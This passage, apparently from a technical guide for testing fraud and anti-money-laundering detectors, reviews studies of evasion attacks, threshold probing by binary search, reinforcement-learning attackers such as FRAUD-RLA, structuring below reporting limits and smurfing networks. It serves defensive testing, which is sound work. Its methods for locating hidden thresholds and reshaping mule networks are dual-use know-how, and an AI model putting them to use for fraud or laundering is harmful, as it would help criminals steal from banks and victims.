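| Detector | Frauds missed before the attack | Evasion rate, no knowledge of the detector | Victims for whom the bank caught the attacker | Planned frauds submitted with full knowledge |
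|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63 / 60 / 62% | 93 / 84 / 68% | 39 / 31 / 32% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85 / 89 / 88% | 44 / 27 / 22% | 68 / 69 / 78% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80 / 84 / 87% | 69 / 49 / 26% | 59 / 57 / 73% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100 / 99 / 98% | 0 / 1 / 5% | 99 / 99 / 97% |
| Anomaly scores with analyst feedback | 10% | 54 / 71 / 84% | 100 / 83 / 36% | 30 / 32 / 28% |
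| BankSealer | 88% | 95 / 81 / 75% | 6 / 20 / 26% | 97 / 22 / 22% |

Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rate as 60% to 100%, though the lowest single result was 45%, from an attacker who had the bank's own training data. BankSealer missed 88% of a different set of simulated frauds before the attack, so missing 75–95% during it is no evidence that preparation helped. The random forest's miss rate rose from 4% to about 60%, which is much better evidence of an effect, even though the two sets of frauds were different.

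Under the first plan, the attackers submitted about 936 frauds to the random forest and stole €650,507. At €2,500 each, that is about 260 successful frauds, or 28% of those submitted, but the reported evasion rate is 63%. The reported rate is an average of each victim's rate, so a victim with two submitted frauds counts as much as one with twenty. That may explain the difference, or the researchers may have stopped counting money once the bank noticed an attack.

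Knowing more about the detector made little difference to how often attackers evaded it. Against the random forest, evasion was 60–63% for attackers who knew nothing about the detector, 57–59% for those with its training data, and 52–65% for those who knew which features it used. But all these attackers could see a month of the victim's transfers and had a large set of transactions from the victim's bank. The result suggests that details of the model add little once a thief has both, and it doesn't apply to someone who has only a card number. The attackers' surrogate models and the detectors also seem to have learned from simulated frauds that followed the same expert-designed recipe, which would make them agree more than they would in practice.

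With full knowledge, the attackers used the detector itself as their surrogate and submitted only frauds that they knew would pass. Their evasion rate was therefore 100% by construction, so the more useful measure is the share of the plan that they could carry out, shown in the last column of the table. Against the random forest, fully informed attackers on the €15,000 plan stole €7.7 million, slightly less than the €8.1 million stolen by those who knew nothing about the detector. The fully informed attackers held back every fraud that would have failed, while the less informed attackers submitted many more and were caught in 68% of cases. In this experiment, full knowledge was more useful for avoiding arrest than for stealing the most money.

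### From 100% to 13.6%

Cartella and colleagues also tried their method on a live fraud detection system. They prepared 44 altered frauds on a surrogate model and then submitted them to the live system. It gave 35 of the 44 (80%) a lower risk score than the original and accepted six (13.6%) without human review.

The 100% result came from loan applications and a model that the attackers could query freely, while the 13.6% came from an undisclosed use case and a live system they couldn't query during preparation. The difference therefore doesn't show how much less effective an attack becomes outside the laboratory. With only 44 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the live result runs from about 6% to 27%. The paper also doesn't report how many of the originals the system would have accepted unaltered.

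Other experiments suggest that such a gap can appear without any live system:

| Practised on | Submitted to | Passed the surrogate | Passed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed surrogate (Cartella and colleagues) | Live system | Not reported | 6 of 44 (13.6%) |
| Neural network (Carminati and colleagues, 2020) | Random forest with the same data and features | 99.3% | 16.1% |
| Random forest (Carminati and colleagues, 2020) | Random forest with later data | 100%, by selection | 60–63%, averaged over victims |
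| Logistic regression (Fok and colleagues) | Random forest with the same data | 36 frauds | 34 of those 36 (94%) |

The 16.1% is an especially useful comparison because the attacker had every advantage, including the ability to edit aggregated features directly. Fok and colleagues' much higher 94% includes only the 36 frauds that had already got past the logistic regression. That model originally caught about 90 frauds, and about 38% of those got past both models. The 94% may also be high because their attack changed every input at once, and large changes probably transfer better than small ones.

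The margin $m$ may explain much of the gap. In the running example, suppose that the surrogate starts with the same scores and threshold as the real detector, but that each point an attacker takes off the surrogate's score takes only half a point off the real one. A fraud that scores 3.0 needs to lose 0.674 points to reach the surrogate's threshold of 2.326. Its real score then falls only to 2.663, and the bank still flags it. If the attacker aims a full point below the threshold, the real score falls to 2.163 and the fraud gets through. For the 569 frauds that the bank originally flagged, ignoring costs:

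| Margin | Pass the surrogate | Pass the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 569 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 569 | 197 |
| 1 | 569 | 365 |
| 2 | 569 | 535 |

The attack always succeeds on the surrogate, but its success rate on the real detector ranges from 0% to 94%, depending on the margin. Real surrogates also make random errors, so a few frauds would get through even with no margin. Cartella and colleagues proposed aiming at a lower threshold in future work, so their method may be able to do better than their 13.6%. A tester should try several margins before concluding that an attack doesn't transfer.

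On this evidence, the direction of a score change transfers better than its size. If each altered fraud's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, a result at least as good as 35 out of 44 would happen about once in 19,000 tries. But the surrogate may not explain the whole effect, because flagged frauds have unusually high scores and almost any change to them may lower those scores. Making random changes of the same size to the same frauds would show how much of the effect came from preparation.

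When attackers prepare on a surrogate, testers have one more success rate to choose from. With a margin of 0.5 in the example, 100% of the altered frauds pass the surrogate and 35% pass the real detector. Of all 1,000 frauds, 63% get through, which is 20 percentage points more than before the attack. It's therefore worth adding to the measures in the one-page specification the number of frauds that pass each stage, the margin, the results for randomly altered frauds, and the share of altered records that a thief could really produce. Laboratory results on other people's data belong in a separate paragraph, as reasons for running the test rather than forecasts of its outcome.

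Even a rate as low as 13.6% may not be reassuring, because it applies to an attacker who submits 44 frauds and ignores the results. A real thief would notice which six had worked and try more like them.

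## Tests with attackers who learn from approvals and declines

An attacker would have learned more from each of the six frauds that Cartella and colleagues got past a live system than from each of the 38 that failed, because successes were rarer. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. If the attacker expected 13.6% of the frauds to get through, each success carried 2.9 bits and each failure 0.2. On average, an attacker learns the most from a decision when approval and decline seem equally likely. A thief who makes only purchases that are nearly always approved therefore earns money but learns very little.

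Some systems can challenge a transaction as well as approve or block it, so each decision gives an attacker up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of information on average.

### How quickly a fixed threshold leaks

The easiest secret to learn is a single number that never changes. Suppose a bank's only rule is to decline online purchases above some amount between €0 and €1,000. A simulated attacker who always tries the middle of the remaining range halves that range with every decision. Narrowing a range of width $R$ to a width of $\delta$ takes

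$$m = \log_2\frac{R}{\delta}$$

decisions, rounded up. That is 10 decisions for a precision of €1 and 14 for a precision of 10 cents. Keeping such a number secret therefore protects it only briefly, and a tester can work this out on paper without simulating anything.

The bank declines about half of these purchases. If every decline costs the thief a card, the search uses up about five cards. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that research on attacks has neglected this kind of cost. They studied image classifiers, including filters for inappropriate pictures, where a flagged upload can get the sender's account closed. They write the cost of an attack as

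$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all submissions, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts the flagged ones, $c_0$ is the small cost of any submission and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. In the standard attacks that they measured, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of submissions. They recommend reporting both counts so that readers can apply their own costs, which is good advice for payment tests too.

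An attacker with few cards to lose can search more cautiously. The title of their paper refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. With one card to lose, the attacker has to start at the lowest amount and go up one step at a time until the bank declines. With $k$ cards to lose, $m$ attempts can tell $N$ possible positions of the threshold apart only if

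$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i} \ge N,$$

because every position needs its own record of approvals and declines, with at most $k$ declines in it. For the range from €0 to €1,000, this gives the following number of attempts in the worst case:

| Cards the attacker can lose | To within €1 | To within 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 45 | 141 |
| 3 | 19 | 40 |
| 5 | 11 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |

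For a fixed number of cards $k$, the number of attempts grows roughly as $N^{1/k}$, so the limit on cards greatly hinders an attacker who has one or two but barely affects one who has ten.

Between these extremes, the best search depends on the relative cost of a decline. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts binary search to any ratio of decline cost to approval cost. If a decline costs ten times as much as an approval, a standard calculation from information theory has the attacker test amounts with about a 17% chance of a decline. This search takes about 15 attempts and loses two or three cards, compared with 10 attempts and five cards for ordinary binary search. A tester who simulates ordinary binary search will therefore overstate how many cards a careful attacker needs. In payments, the attacker does even better because each approved purchase also brings in goods.

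### Noise and many features

All these searches assume that every answer is correct. In practice the bank may decline a small purchase because the card is empty, and one misleading answer sends the attacker into the wrong half of the range. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers mislead at random, the attacker needs roughly

$$\frac{\log_2 N}{1 - H(\varepsilon)}, \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon),$$

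answers at the least. To find the threshold to within €1, that is about 19 answers when 10% of them mislead, 84 when 30% do, and 340 when 40% do. Noise of this kind multiplies the number of answers, but the number still grows only with the logarithm of the precision. (A bank can add noise on purpose by varying its threshold at random, which a later section covers.)

Card histories that the attacker can't see cause a worse kind of noise. The same €240 purchase may pass on one card and fail on another, so there is no single threshold amount, and the attacker can only estimate the share of cards on which each purchase would pass. By the usual statistical standards, the attacker needs nearly 400 attempts at each purchase to tell one that passes 60% of the time from one that passes 50% of the time.

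A search on the amount finds the threshold for only one hour and one shop, so a thief needs more decisions when the model uses more features. The thief in the one-page specification can choose among 168 hours of the week and 200 shops, and 33,600 separate searches would take about 336,000 decisions. If the effects of hour and shop on the threshold amount simply add up, 367 searches and about 3,700 decisions are enough. Images have far more features than payments, and avoiding flags can take many more submissions. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned one image attack to be more cautious, which cut flagged submissions by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but required 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones, an increase no thief could match with purchases.

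A thief only needs to find one kind of purchase that is usually approved, which may take far fewer attempts than learning how the detector treats every kind.

### Learning from frozen accounts

Criminals can also learn from what happens to other people. In Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, money launderers watch which accounts the authorities freeze. If the authorities freeze every account with a risk score of at least $\tau$, no frozen account can score below $\tau$. The launderers therefore take the lowest score among the frozen accounts as their estimate of the threshold:

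$$\hat\tau_t = \min\{\hat y_e : e \in \mathcal{H}_t\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the set of accounts frozen before time $t$, and $\hat y_e$ is the score of account $e$.

The estimate starts too high and falls as more accounts are frozen. If the scores of $n$ frozen accounts are spread evenly between $\tau$ and 1, the estimate is too high by $(1-\tau)/(n+1)$ on average. With a threshold of 0.5, the average error is 0.05 after 9 freezes and 0.005 after 99, so ten times the precision takes about ten times as many freezes. A launderer who could choose what to test would need only three or four more tests for the same improvement, but one who only watches loses nothing when someone else's account is frozen.

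The formula needs the scores of the frozen accounts, but a launderer sees only that an account is frozen. A surrogate model could estimate the scores, but the minimum would then tend to come from an account whose score the surrogate had badly underestimated. A single account frozen for another reason, such as a court order, would also permanently lower the threshold estimate. Both errors make the launderer too cautious. A tester who uses this attacker should give it estimated scores and replace the minimum with a more robust statistic, such as the fifth percentile.

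Ni and colleagues also simulated launderers who respond to a fixed threshold of 0.5, using a synthetic set of 1.4 million transactions. The launderers split large transfers by a factor of 2.3 and made transfers 65% as often as before. The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary similar to average precision, fell from 0.474 to 0.413 on the first test day and from 0.469 to 0.401 on the second. The size of the launderers' response depends on an assumed formula for the cost of adapting, so it isn't a forecast of what real launderers would do.

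Their theoretical result is that a fixed threshold's regret grows in proportion to time. Regret is the system's loss minus the loss of the best fixed policy on the *same* transactions. In the earlier retraining example, a bank that keeps its threshold at 2.326 accumulates at least 24,400 of regret every month, because a threshold of 2.226 would have cost that much less on the same payments. But actually moving to 2.226 raised the cost, because the fraudsters adapted. Growing regret therefore shows that adversaries are exploiting the threshold, but not that another fixed threshold would do better once they adapt to it.

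### FRAUD-RLA as a simulated attacker

A tester who wants to include hidden histories and several features at once needs an attacker that can learn from unreliable answers. Lunghi and colleagues built FRAUD-RLA for this. It uses reinforcement learning and treats each payment as a separate, one-step decision. The rounds follow the threat model described earlier, and the attacker receives a reward of 1 for an approval or 0 for a decline. Each round brings another card, so the only thing that carries over is what the attacker has learned. Its aim is to maximise

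$$\sum_{t=1}^{t_{\max}} \big(1 - f(x_{c,t},\, x_{k,t},\, x_{u,t})\big),$$

the number of approved frauds in the whole run. Failures during the learning period count against this total, which is where the exploration-exploitation trade-off comes in.

FRAUD-RLA makes this trade-off with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. A small neural network takes the known features and outputs a normal distribution over possible payments. The attacker draws a payment from this distribution at random, and a second network predicts the chance of approval. Suppose the distribution of amounts centres on €300 and the predicted chance is 40%, with an approval counted as 1 and a decline as 0. If the attacker draws €180 and the bank approves, the result is 0.6 better than predicted, so PPO makes amounts near €180 more likely. If the attacker draws €420 and the bank declines, the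 result is 0.4 worse than predicted, so PPO makes amounts near €420 less likely. PPO also limits how far each update can move the distribution, so a few lucky approvals don't change it too much.

FRAUD-RLA learns both the centre and the width of the distribution it samples from. A wider distribution lets it explore more, while a narrower one keeps it close to what has worked. It also learns how the features should vary together, since a large amount might be approved at a luxury shop but declined elsewhere.

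Lunghi and colleagues tested FRAUD-RLA on payments from the Fraud Detection Handbook's generator, on the European card data, and on three artificial classification problems of increasing difficulty. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each. FRAUD-RLA started without any data and used the same settings throughout. They compared it with simple mimicry attacks, which fitted a statistical distribution to genuine payments and drew the controllable features from it. Giving the mimicry attacks more than 1,000 payments to learn from barely improved their results.

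The table below shows the results for the most restricted attackers. On the generator's data, they could see neither the customer's nor the merchant terminal's aggregated features. On the other data, they controlled a quarter of the features, knew another quarter and could not see the rest. Each cell gives the forest's result first and the network's second.

| Data | Frauds missed without an attack | Best mimicry attack | FRAUD-RLA, average over 4,000 attempts |
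|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook generator | 18% / 19% | 26% / 33% | 28% / 97% |
| European cards | 9% / 10% | 34% / 26% | 64% / 96% |
| Artificial, easy | 0% / 0% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 96% |
| Artificial, intermediate | 1% / 1% | 4% / 8% | 7% / 88% |
| Artificial, hard | 26% / 17% | 37% / 33% | 61% / 87% |

On the generator's data, the two detectors had almost the same recall in the held-out test, at 82% and 81%, so a bank would have had little reason to prefer either. When the attacker learned from the detectors' decisions, the forest let through 10 percentage points more fraud than in the held-out test, and the network let through 78 points more. The best mimicry attack showed a much smaller difference between the two, getting 26% of frauds past the forest and 33% past the network.

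Random forests are vulnerable to these attacks. The forest let through 64% of frauds on the European data, and 75% on the generator's data when the attacker controlled every feature.

### What the averages hide

Early failures pull these averages down. Subtracting the successes in the first 300 and first 1,000 attempts gives the approximate success rate in each stage. For the generator's data:

| Detector and features out of the attacker's sight | Attempts 1–300 | 301–1,000 | 1,001–4,000 | Best mimicry |
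|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, none | 15% | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| Forest, terminal's | 12% | 35% | 61% | 57% |
| Forest, customer's | 32% | 68% | 80% | 66% |
| Forest, both | 24% | 25% | 29% | 26% |
| Network, none | 72% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Network, both | 80% | 99% | 98% | 33% |

When the attacker controlled every feature, FRAUD-RLA's success rate against the forest averaged 75% over the whole run, compared with 86% for mimicry, but it had caught up by the last 3,000 attempts. Which attack is more dangerous depends on how long it can run. In the first 300 attempts, FRAUD-RLA got about 45 frauds through, while mimicry would have got about 258.

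FRAUD-RLA did better against the network with the aggregated features hidden (97% overall) than when it could set them all (89%). The best possible attack can't get worse when the attacker gains control of more features, so 89% must understate what such an attacker could achieve. With more features to set, FRAUD-RLA had more to learn and probably more chance of breaking a rule. Lunghi and colleagues suggest trying contextual bandits, which are simpler learning algorithms for one-step problems. It makes sense to run several learners and report the best result.

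To explain why the network was so much weaker, Lunghi and colleagues point to earlier research in which random forests also proved more robust. One possible explanation is that a network can let one input outweigh all the others, which is harder in a forest that averages many separate trees. The weakness may also be an artifact of the test. FRAUD-RLA draws every controllable feature from a continuous distribution, and Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't handle categories. If the controllable features included the generator's yes-or-no inputs for night and weekend, the attack could have submitted a payment with a night value of 0.4. A forest trained on zeros and ones would treat 0.4 as either no or yes, but a network could give the payment a score unlike that of any real one. Rounding these inputs before scoring would show how much of the 97% remains.

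### Making the test stricter

The amounts need a similar check. In FRAUD-RLA, the hidden aggregated features stay the same whatever amount the attacker chooses, even though some of them should include that amount. Recomputing them after every payment, as recommended earlier, also allows attacks that a one-step attacker can't plan, such as making a few small purchases on a card before a large one.

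The forest's 28% may be too low, because its false-positive rate on the balanced data was about 4.3%, as calculated earlier. The attack should run again at the threshold the bank would use.

The rules in the experiment are also unrealistic, and it's hard to tell which side they favour. They reject any payment with a feature in the most extreme 10% of its training values. A bank that did this would probably turn away several percent of its honest customers for each feature, so the rules are too strict in this respect. But they include nothing like the scoring rule from the first section, which compares a payment with one made an hour earlier on another continent. The attacker had no way to avoid extreme values in the hidden features, so the 97% also suggests that the rules rarely caught them. Using the bank's own rules, and counting their false alerts along with the model's, would fix these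 problems.

The experiment limits the number of attempts to 4,000 but doesn't limit the number of cards. Every round supplies another card, even if the bank has just declined several. Suppose instead that a thief can reuse each card until the bank declines it. From the averages above, 4,000 attempts would use up about 120 cards against the network and about 2,880 against the forest. A group with 500 cards could therefore finish the attack on the network, with 3,880 successful frauds, but would run out of cards against the forest after about 665 attempts and 165 successes. If each card works only once, both attacks need 4,000 cards. A limit on cards therefore barely affects the attack on the network if cards can be reused but cuts it short if they can't, which is a good reason to vary both the number of cards and how long each one lasts.

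Feedback in the experiment is immediate and final, and Lunghi and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work. A stricter test would tell the attacker at once that a payment was approved, then take away the card and reverse the reward if simulated investigators caught the fraud within two days. In two days, a group making 500 attempts a day would make about 1,000 more, some of them copies of a payment that had only seemed to work. The tester should also apply the bank's limits on how often a card can be used, and retrain the model during the run if the bank would do so over the same period.

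Finally, FRAUD-RLA earns the same reward for a €5 purchase as for a €500 one, so it could reach a high success rate without stealing much if the detector ignores small amounts. Using the profit measure from the threat model as the reward fixes this. The attacker may then evade detection less often but cause larger losses.

These changes push the result in different directions, so nobody can correct the published 28% and 97% by calculation alone. Lunghi and colleagues expect that FRAUD-RLA would need adapting before it could work against a real system. The experiment is good evidence that two detectors with the same held-out recall can perform very differently against an attacker who learns, but much weaker evidence of how much fraud such an attacker would get past a particular bank.

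### Do real fraudsters learn this way?

Fraudsters react to declines. The best evidence is a pattern He and colleagues found in Ant International's payments, in which somebody tries several cards at one amount and then tries again at a lower one.

He and colleagues also ran their method without the parts of the reward that link a payment to the previous outcome, such as the part for switching cards after a rejection. The generated frauds were then less useful for training. For the company's own detector, the gain in recall fell from 1.6 percentage points to 0.7, and a small gain in AUC became a small loss. This suggests that fraudsters' reactions to outcomes follow patterns that a detector can use.

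Neither result shows that anyone was searching for a threshold. A thief who tries a lower amount may think that the card is nearly empty. Trying two fixed amounts is also very different from gradually narrowing in on a number. About 96% of the fraudulent sequences didn't match the rule based on this pattern.

Card testing is the clearest case of automated probing. Criminals submit payments through a merchant to find out which stolen cards still work. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* counted more than 1,350 merchants that criminals used for this in 2025, 94% of which had not appeared in its earlier data. It also identified seven testing services that had begun to exploit the payment pages of large, legitimate organisations, including a US state court system. The high share of new merchants fits the company's explanation that criminals move on as the old ones attract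 suspicion. These groups automate their attempts, use the responses and avoid known controls. But they learn from an approval that the card works, and very little about how a bank's model would score a €240 purchase on it.

In February 2026, Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them* quoted Andries Maritz, a product manager at the authentication company Entersekt, describing attackers who use AI to probe a bank's controls, observe whether it flags a payment, and focus on the weakest defences. FRAUD-RLA simulates almost exactly this kind of attacker. However, the article doesn't identify a bank, a case or a number of attempts, and Entersekt sells protection against such attacks. Maritz's account is plausible and may draw on incidents that customers won't let the company discuss, but outsiders can't check it.

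Recorded Future reports that in April 2025 a criminal using the name "d0ctrine" publicly described how AI shopping agents could automate fraud, imitate human behaviour and evade checks on behaviour and devices. The description shows interest and some technical thought, but it doesn't document an attack on a bank, and Recorded Future also sells fraud intelligence. The JPMorganChase executive quoted earlier gave no data to support the claim that criminals probe banks' defences together. The published account of the January 2023 attack doesn't explain how fraudsters might have found flaws in that company's system.

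Police forces, card networks and central banks are better placed to document a case because they may be able to link attempts across several banks. To show that criminals had learned a model's behaviour automatically, investigators would need both the declined and the successful attempts, in order, and evidence that one group made them. Seized software that chose each payment from earlier outcomes would be stronger evidence. Total fraud losses can't show that this happened because they leave out the failed attempts from which the attacker learned.

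A bank can look for some of this evidence itself by linking attempts that share a device, a delivery address or a receiving account, and checking whether the amounts fall after a decline, rise after an approval, and change by smaller and smaller steps. It also knows why it declined each payment. If fraudsters lower the amount just as often after a decline for lack of funds as after one for suspected fraud, they are probably doing so in case the funds are too low. If they react differently to the two, they may be able to tell them apart, and the bank should check what its decline messages reveal. Honest customers also retry failed payments, so the bank needs to compare the fraudulent sequences with theirs.

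If the logs show only a few manual retries, a simulated attacker limited to 20 or 50 attempts deserves the most attention, because it is closer to current fraud than one with 4,000. The longer run is still worth doing, because finding no automated search in the logs is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. If an attacker spread attempts over many devices and accounts, the bank would be unable to link them into a sequence.

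## Searching for fraud just below the alert threshold

Frauds by criminals who adapt should collect just under the alert threshold, among payments that nobody normally investigates. A tester can look for these frauds in a bank's live data, without simulating the criminals.

Banks have the longest experience of this with money laundering, where one of the thresholds is public.

### Cash just under $10,000

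American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Senator Kennedy's office said in *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025) that Congress hadn't changed this figure for more than 50 years, and announced a bill to raise it to $30,000. In January 2026, a House committee voted 30 to 24 to approve a bill with the same increase, ABA Banking Journal reported in *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). In September, the Treasury was also considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), but the figure was still $10,000.

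Structuring, or splitting a sum to avoid the report, is a crime even if the money doesn't come from crime. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in twelve months, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. For offences since September 1994, prosecutors have only had to prove that the defendant meant to evade the report, as the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring* explains.

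A deposit just below a threshold is a reason to investigate, but on its own it is weak evidence of a crime because deposit records don't show the depositor's purpose. A restaurant that deposits $9,200 every Friday may take in $9,200 a week. In 2014, the Internal Revenue Service changed its practice after press reports that it had arbitrarily seized money from people who made deposits under $10,000. An innocent owner could spend $20,000 or more on legal proceedings to recover the money.

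Occasionally a bank can see a customer adapt. A customer might ask to deposit $10,400, learn that the bank would have to report it, and ask to deposit $9,900 instead. The bank should then report the attempt as suspicious. Usually, though, only the smaller deposit appears in the data.

Investigators can look for structuring by comparing places with different reporting thresholds. On 2 September 2026, FinCEN renewed an order for certain businesses near the Mexican border, such as cheque cashers and currency exchangers. Until 1 March 2027, those in listed postcodes of eight counties must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. FinCEN also encourages them to report apparent structuring below $1,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. If customers are avoiding these reports, amounts just under $1,000 should be more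 common at businesses inside the listed postcodes than at similar businesses outside. If they are equally common, customers probably have some other reason for choosing those amounts. If the national threshold rose from $10,000 to $30,000, investigators could make the same comparison over time, because any excess that structuring causes just under $10,000 should then shrink.

### Putting the split sums together

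The simplest defence against structuring is to add up each customer's transactions over a day or a week. Criminals can get around this by recruiting money mules, known in this role as smurfs, who each receive part of the money in their own accounts and pass it on. Suppose account A sends \$9,500 to each of B, C and D, and all three forward it to E. No two accounts exchange more than \$9,500, but \$28,500 has moved from A to E. *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) explains that banks' rules often miss this because they monitor each pair of accounts separately.

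Their method, GARG-AML, ignores the amounts and scores each account on who pays whom around it. It starts with the account's direct counterparties and the accounts two steps away, which are the counterparties' own counterparties. In the example, B, C and D are one step from A, and E is two steps away. In a pure smurfing scheme, every mule deals with the same destination, the mules don't pay one another, and neither do the accounts two steps away. The score is

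$$\text{score} = d_{12} - \frac{l_{11}\,d_{11} + l_{22}\,d_{22}}{l_{11} + l_{22}}.$$

Here $d_{12}$ is the share of possible links that exist between direct counterparties and two-step accounts, $d_{11}$ is the same share among the direct counterparties, and $d_{22}$ among the two-step accounts. The weights $l_{11}$ and $l_{22}$ are proportional to the number of possible links in each group. The score runs from −1 to 1. Account A gets 1, because all three mules pay E and none pays another mule. If B and C also paid each other, one of the three possible links between mules would exist, and A's score would be 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

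This works best when the mules make no payments outside the scheme. Suppose each of the three mules also makes everyday payments to ten people whom the other mules don't pay. There are now 31 accounts two steps from A and 93 possible links from the mules to those accounts. Of these links, 33 exist, so A's score falls to 33/93, or 0.355. An honest account with three counterparties, each of whom pays ten different people, scores 30/90, or 0.333. The mules' everyday payments have therefore brought A's score close to that of an honest account.

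Deprez and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. They added smurfing schemes with two to ten mules each to 66 simulated networks, in three different ways, and measured how well the score ranked the accounts involved:

| Accounts in the scheme | AUC, score alone | AUC, decision tree that uses the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the rest of the network | 0.875 | 0.975 |
| New mules between existing accounts | 0.755 | 0.936 |
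| Existing accounts throughout | 0.405 | 0.738 |

An AUC of 0.405 is worse than guessing. Part of the reason may be that each network contained all three kinds of scheme. If the third row counted launderers in the two easier kinds as innocent, they would score higher than the launderers in the third kind and lower the AUC. The researchers divided accounts at random between training and testing, which made the decision tree's task easier because it could learn from some members of a scheme and then be tested on others. On two larger simulated datasets from IBM, almost no account scored above 0.5, so a bank that used 0.5 as its alert threshold would catch almost no launderers.

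Changing the amounts doesn't affect the GARG-AML score, so the score is a useful addition to rules based on amounts. But launderers could adapt to it too. If B, C and D each paid a different second mule, and those second mules paid E, then E would be three steps from A and A's score would fall from 1 to 0.33. The extra mules cost money and may keep some of the money they move. A tester should let simulated launderers choose the layout of their network at a realistic price per account, since otherwise the test only covers schemes that the method's designers thought of.

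### Frauds that moved and frauds that stopped

The bank already investigates cases that score above its private alert threshold. In the running example, adaptation moves 365 frauds from above the threshold to scores within 0.1 below it. Before adaptation, about 40 in 2,400 alerts with scores between 2.326 and 2.426 were frauds, and now none are. Investigators who sort their results by score could notice that the frauds are missing without extra work.

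The fraudsters may have moved below the threshold or given up, and these two explanations for the gap call for opposite responses. Yeh, Lee and Pan describe what can happen when fraudsters give up in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*. All three work for Persona, which sells identity checks, so they have an interest in how customers judge such systems. In their example, a new model for catching stolen identity documents does very well in offline tests. Within hours of its release, fraudsters stop using stolen documents because the documents no longer work. The model's measured precision and recall collapse because few frauds are left to catch, so its owners withdraw it and the fraudsters return.

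Precision falls because the false alerts continue after the frauds stop. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that catches 950 frauds at 95% precision, which implies 50 false alerts. Once it catches fewer than 50 frauds, more than half of its alerts are false, even though it treats honest customers as before. Recall also falls if most of the attacks that stop are ones the model was catching.

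Both explanations produce identical alerts in the running example:

| Per million payments | Nobody adapts | 365 frauds move below the threshold | 365 frauds stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds among the alerts | 569 | 204 | 204 |
| Precision | 5.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Recall | 56.9% | 20.4% | 32.1% |
| Frauds that the bank approves | 431 | 796 | 431 |
| Frauds in the band from 2.226 to 2.326 | 39 | 404 | 39 |
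| Frauds expected in a random 300 from that band | 4 | 36 | 4 |

The bank can't calculate recall yet, but it can spend a few days investigating 300 payments from the band just below the alert threshold. A result of 4 frauds would be clearly different from a result of 36.

### Below-the-line testing

Below-the-line testing means investigating a random sample of transactions from just under the alert threshold. It matters more for money laundering than for card fraud, because laundering has no victim who will dispute the payment later.

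The hardest choice is how far down to look. In the example, the frauds are all within 0.1 of the threshold, but a tester wouldn't know this. A band that is too wide fills up with legitimate payments:

| Width of band | Payments in it | Frauds in it | Fraud share | Share if nobody had adapted | Frauds expected in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,404 | 404 | 11.9% | 1.3% | 36, instead of 4 |
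| 0.5 | 24,400 | 546 | 2.2% | 0.75% | 7, instead of 2 |
| 1.0 | 83,000 | 676 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2, instead of 1 |

With a band 1 point wide, 300 investigations would reveal almost nothing. It's better to divide the area below the threshold into narrow strips and take a separate sample from each. If strip $h$ contains $N_h$ payments, and investigators find $x_h$ frauds among the $n_h$ that they check, the estimated number of frauds in all the strips together is

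$$\hat F = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}.$$

Suppose the tester checks 100 payments in each of the first three strips, each 0.1 wide, and finds 12, 1 and 1 frauds. The strips contain 3,404, 3,780 and 4,662 payments, so the tester estimates about 493 frauds in total, most of them in the first strip. The true total is 478.

The team should pick payments at random within each strip, without excluding any that customers have already disputed. Analysts may find more fraud by picking payments that look odd, but nobody could calculate a fraud rate from their choices. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' partner could check 100 cards a day, so 300 cases would take a whole team with that capacity three days. Checking 10 a day for a month instead would show whether the fraud rate is changing.

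Investigators shouldn't know which cases came from below the threshold, because they may expect those to be innocent and check them less carefully. The tester can hide the scores and mix the sample with ordinary alerts. Adding some cases with known outcomes also makes it possible to measure the investigators' mistakes. If they recognise a share $d$ of real frauds, wrongly call a share $e$ of legitimate payments fraud, and call a share $q$ of the sample fraud, then the corrected fraud rate is

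$$\hat p = \frac{q - e}{d - e}.$$

With $d$ = 80% and $e$ = 1%, investigators would report about 31 frauds in the sample of 300 instead of 36, which hardly changes the conclusion. Mistakes matter more in a band with little fraud. At a true rate of 1.3%, about half of the payments these investigators report as fraud would be legitimate. When there are only a few positive cases, a second investigator should recheck all of them.

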